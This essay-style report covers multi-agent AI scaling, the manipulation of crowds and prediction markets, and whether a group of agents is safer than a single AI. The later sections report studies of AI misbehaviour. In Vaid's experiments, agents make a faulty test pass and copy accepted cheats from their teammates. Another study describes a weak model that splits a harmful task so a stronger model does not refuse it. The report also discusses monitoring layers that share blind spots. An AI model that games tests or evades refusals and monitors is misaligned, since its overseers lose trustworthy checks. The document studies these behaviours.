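In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that, in general, adding agents to a team solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam disputes the idea that millions of AI agents could improve AI so fast that it would soon far exceed human ability, arguing that models of such an "intelligence explosion" assume much larger gains from extra agents than experiments have found.

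One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship were constant, each doubling of tokens would yield about 7 per cent more experiments. This is weak evidence about large teams of agents, because experiments also need computer chips, and researchers may have used the extra tokens for better analysis. Naam also acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like, so extrapolating to a billion agents is very uncertain.

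The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much efficiency agents lose by working in a team (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, so in principle it could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. The next table extends that estimate to larger teams.

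| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times |

If the estimate holds for teams this large, 10,000 agents waste between 94 and 99 per cent of their tokens compared with one agent that could keep working. But in 88 hours they would still do as much as that one agent would in ten months to six years. Ord had hoped the losses would be greater, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

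Part of the loss comes from steps that must happen in sequence, as in Amdahl's law. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of such steps. Suppose a proof needs 20 ideas in sequence, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance per hour of finding the next one. A checker confirms each idea, and all the agents then continue from it.

| Agents sharing their progress | Average time to find all 20 ideas |
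|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours |
| 100 | 32 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 hours |

The first hundred agents make the search more than 60 times as fast, but the next 9,900 save only 12 hours. This supports Naam's argument, since the extra agents only add speed, and that gain shrinks as their number grows. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, raises a similar problem for research as a whole. It argues that forecasts of very rapid progress need to consider how much research effort people can use at once, as well as the total amount.

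The same example supports the strongest objection to Naam, that speed and ability are hard to separate when time is limited. In 100 hours, one agent would have practically no chance of finding all 20 ideas, and neither would any of 10,000 agents working separately. A hundred agents who shared their progress would almost certainly succeed. A single agent could match them only if it could work for 2,000 hours without losing track of the problem. If it couldn't, the team could solve a problem that no member could solve alone, even with unlimited time.

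Naam's measurements may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers have often coordinated agents by giving them fixed roles, and predicts that training will replace this. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, reports in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that this has already begun. He had expected that people would have to design agent teams as carefully as companies, but concluded in October that AI can learn to organise the work itself. Better organisation would reduce duplicated effort and lost messages, but it would not produce an idea that none of the agents could have.

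How strongly the Navier–Stokes result counts against Naam depends on how easily ideas can be checked. Lean can test a mathematical idea with little computing time, and 10,000 agents can use it at once. Testing a new way of training AI usually means training a model, which takes chips and time however many agents are waiting. Extra agents would then mostly add untested ideas, unless they were also better at predicting which ones were worth testing.

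## How groups are manipulated, and what harm a capable group could do

The methods described so far work only if most members are trying to get the answer right. An open system can't guarantee this, because people who care about the result may join to change it, and one person can join many times online.

### Fake members and coordinated votes

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many members of a group. In 2002 John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that a system can practically never rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches for its members' identities.

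The damage fake answers do depends on the rule for combining answers. If someone had slipped 100 extra cards marked 2,000 lb in among the 787 guesses at Plymouth, the mean would have risen from 1,197 lb to about 1,288 lb. The median would have risen by less than 10 lb, because it depends on how many guesses lie on each side of it, not how far away they are. Someone would have needed more fake cards than real ones to put the median wherever they liked.

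Majority votes are easy to manipulate when the honest members are only slightly better than chance. If 10,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is right 98 per cent of the time, but the correct answer leads by only 200 votes on average. Adding 200 fake members who all vote for the wrong answer cuts accuracy to 50 per cent, and adding 400 cuts it to about 2 per cent. If each honest voter were right 60 per cent of the time, an attacker would need 2,000 fake members to cut accuracy to 50 per cent.

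Real people can coordinate their votes too. Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote of people who hold a digital token. In March 2025 the holders voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. Traders complained that one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts.

### Pushing a market's price

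Opening more accounts doesn't help a manipulator move a market's price, because the price depends on the money spent. Under Hanson's formula, 50 shares cost the same whether one account buys them or fifty do. But moving the price can still be cheap. If an event has a 50 per cent chance and b is 100, a manipulator pays about $28 for 50 "yes" shares that are worth $25 on average. Pushing the price from 50 to 62 cents costs the manipulator about $3 on average.

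When someone manipulates the price in a prediction market, other traders can profit by pushing it back, so many economists expected manipulation to fade quickly. In an experiment Colin Camerer published in 1998, random bets on racehorses seemed to have no effect on the odds after about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts to manipulate prediction markets had little effect, except briefly.

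Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. The table shows how the gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down shrank over time.

| Time since the trades | Gap in average price (percentage points) | Share of the push undone |
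|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

More than half of the effect was still there after two months. One explanation is that traders have limited money. In a simulation of 11 traders with different beliefs, the price moved only about 40 per cent of the way back to its original level, because no trader wanted to risk enough to undo the rest. If traders also treat the new price as information about the event, they undo even less of the change.

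In markets with above-median trading the day before the push, other traders undid 51 per cent of it within a week, compared with 19 per cent in quieter markets. They also undid more of it when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, presumably because they could compare the price with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The average market had only 27 traders, and the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to push, so the experiment is good evidence about small markets but much weaker evidence about Polymarket's largest. In a follow-up with 110 real-money markets, where a push of 4 points cost $15.72 on average, the effects were similar. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push in a very large market might last even longer, because it would cost more to reverse, but they have not tested this.

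Slightly manipulating a prediction market's price does little harm to its average accuracy. Moving a well-calibrated price by 5 percentage points worsens its expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Manipulation is more dangerous when people act on the price, for example by giving up on a candidate whose chances seem to have fallen.

Manipulation is often hard to distinguish from informed betting. In October 2024, about $30 million of bets on Donald Trump raised his odds on Polymarket, and many observers suspected an attempt to make him look stronger. The French trader behind the bets said profit was the only aim, and made a fortune when Trump won.

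### Trading on secrets

Insider trading differs from manipulation because insiders who bet on what they know usually make a price more accurate. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) describes the first American insider trading case on a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier involved in planning the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, bet about $34,000 on Polymarket contracts about Maduro and made more than $400,000.

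Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. In October the court was still considering whether the bets were insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The trial is set for December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*). In May authorities charged a Google software engineer, who is accused of making more than $1.2 million from the company's confidential information (Law360, *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*). The engineer bet on what people were searching for on Google.

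These cases may be a small part of the total. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Mitts and Ofir that flagged about $143 million in profits on bets whose size, timing and success did not look like ordinary speculation. This pattern does not prove wrongdoing, since skilled traders also win often. Suspected cases occur in both lightly and heavily traded markets. *ForesightFlow* (2026) lists eight, in markets with between $148,000 and $2.57 billion in trades, and reports that they did not cluster in the largest.

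Accurate prices can do harm if they reveal a secret. Anyone watching the contracts on Maduro could have taken a sudden price rise as a warning of the raid. Insiders also take money from the casual traders a market depends on, who may leave if they keep losing.

Worse, someone could bet on an event and then cause it. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, distinguish this from trading on confidential information. A person who buys contracts at 10 cents and can make the event happen stands to gain nine times the stake, so the market can reward causing the event as well as predicting it. They explain that in American commodities law, trading on non-public information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Some exchanges ban more than the law does.

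### What the defences cost

Identity checks are the most direct defence against fake members, and they can also catch insiders. Kalshi compares its users' names with lists of campaign staff, who may not bet on elections, and searches social media and employment records. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that the company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was looking into a handful of small bets that had picked the right person.

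Such checks reduce members' privacy and may drive away people who know something important but would suffer for revealing it. They can also push insiders elsewhere. Van Dyke allegedly used software that hides a user's location to reach Polymarket's offshore exchange. Checks on AI agents have to establish who runs each one, because a single person can run thousands without faking anything.

Robust averages, such as the median, need no information about who the members are, but they lose some accuracy when everyone is honest. If errors follow a normal distribution, a median needs about 57 per cent more members to be as accurate as a mean. It also treats a well-informed outlier the same as a fake one.

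Rewards for accuracy make lying expensive. If a member believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p, so honesty is the best policy for anyone paid by that score. Members who give false forecasts lose money, and lose influence too if the group weights them by past accuracy. But an attacker can build up a good record on unimportant questions and then lie about the one that matters. A prize for first place alone is also risky, because it encourages long-shot forecasts that are unlikely to be right but would stand out if they were. And accuracy rewards, unlike medians and identity checks, work only if someone will eventually know the answer.

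### How honest members go wrong

When nobody has an answer key, organisers often reward members for agreeing with one another. For example, a survey might pay $1 for giving the majority's answer to whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that it isn't, but expect most others to say "yes", will earn more by saying "yes". Unlike people in an information cascade, they know the crowd they are following is wrong. The token-holders who settle Polymarket's disputes face this temptation, because the system pays those who vote with the majority and fines those who don't.

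Members can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI model. Suppose half the variance of each person's error comes from the model they use and half is their own. If everyone uses one model, the average of a million people's answers is only about as accurate as the average of two independent people's. If they divide equally among five models whose errors are independent, it is about as accurate as the average of ten. Real models share errors, so the true figure would be lower. Schoenegger and colleagues' small experiment with a shared assistant showed no consistent sign of this problem.

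When many people in a crowd depend on the same few models, an attacker can also influence them by planting false information where a popular model will find it, without creating any fake members.

Dividing work creates a different danger, because people may not know what they are helping to do. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War did not know that they were producing uranium for an atomic bomb. They did their own jobs competently but had no chance to object to the project's purpose. People who do online tasks can be just as unaware of what their work is for. A worker who labels faces in photographs can't tell whether the labels will help find missing children or political opponents.

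AI models can be misled in the same way. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a weak model with few safeguards could split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and pass the hard ones to a stronger model that would have refused the whole task. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe the related "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to determine who is responsible for a result when many agents contribute to it.

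### Cheating in teams of AI agents

Agents can also learn bad conduct from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, a total that counts an agent again in each round of the longer experiments. Each agent had to write a program and could run tests on it, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass were therefore cheating.

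Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

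The gap between 94 and 4 per cent probably overstates the influence of teammates. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and teams with only honest work on record were more likely to be working on problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid made a cleaner comparison in an experiment by writing the record in advance and varying only the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | Cheated with no cheat on record | Cheated with one accepted cheat on record |
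|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still very large, but not universal. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of the models may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

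Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated. Even with a cheat marked as rejected, the record still showed agents a method that passed the tests. Agents also carried the habit over to new tasks. When they moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

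Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Differences between problems may again explain part of this gap. But on the first problem cheating also rose in every round, from 11 to 30 per cent in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

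The experiments show that released models can pick up cheating from shared work without further training, so testing each model alone may miss the problem. They do not show how often this happens in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem, and an agent could pass only by cheating. Most problems in ordinary work have an honest solution, so agents should have less reason to cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. This would protect the checker that a parallel search relies on, though someone has to write the hidden tests and keep them secret.

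### Whether a group is safer than a single AI

Some advocates of human computation have presented it as a safer alternative to AI. Turk, in *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*, reports that Michelucci and Dickinson's systems could address problems such as climate change without AI's existential risks. The researchers were more careful than Turk's wording, and warned that people could design such systems to spread disinformation, incite panic or steal information. Michelucci's motto was "always build in a kill switch", and he wanted people to keep control of the overall goals.

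A system that needs people at every step stops when they stop, and it cannot pursue a goal that all of them refuse to serve. It also improves slowly. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Rufus Pollock's notes on the book, that efforts to organise people better raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. This slow pace leaves time to notice mistakes, which a rapidly improving AI might not.

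People can cause existential harm without AI, as nuclear weapons show. Bostrom describes an organisation of very well coordinated workers who could run most kinds of business and invent most technologies. It might still neglect precautions against existential risks, grow explosively for a while and then collapse. Bostrom concludes that a powerful collective need be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise". A group made up of people therefore avoids the risk of a machine with goals of its own, but it could still do something disastrous.

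The distinction between human and AI systems is also fading, because software that sends small tasks to people can send them to AI agents instead. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Each agent would pass on tasks that others could do better. People might belong to the network as specialists who do narrow jobs while the agents set the goals, and a kill switch would be of little use to them if they didn't know what they were part of.

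Such a network could be hard to recognise. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network might become more capable gradually, as people connect agents from different companies. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems in many subjects that no member could solve alone.

No known network meets that standard. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved a problem that no single agent had solved, but only in mathematics, and MoltBook's two million agents did worse than leading models working alone. The argument also depends on single agents remaining limited. The paper, published in December 2025, put most models' limit at software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more likely that general ability will come from a single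 model rather than a network.

The best argument that groups are safer is that their members can inspect the work and object to it. Vaid tested objections by having honest agents post warnings in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after one warning. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, so timing and authority matter. In another case that Vaid cites, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no way to stop it from spreading.

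Someone is also more likely to object if a group's members differ. Bostrom notes that human groups are inefficient partly because their members want different things, and that a "copy clan" of identical programs with a common goal would avoid this. But disagreement is also a safeguard, since someone may refuse to take part or tell outsiders. Thirty copies of one model are less likely than a varied group to include a dissenter, much as they are less likely to include a member with the right answer when the others are wrong.

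People outside the group can also inspect it, because anyone with access can read the agents' messages, while a single model's internal calculations are much harder to interpret. But OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and one person working full time would need nearly four years to read them at ten seconds each. In practice, other AI models would have to do most of the reading, and they might share the agents' blind spots.

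Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection, including markets that limit what agents can do, safety training for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They point out that this works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. If four independent layers each miss one dangerous act in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all four share, at least one dangerous act in 20 gets through, and adding more layers with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below that.
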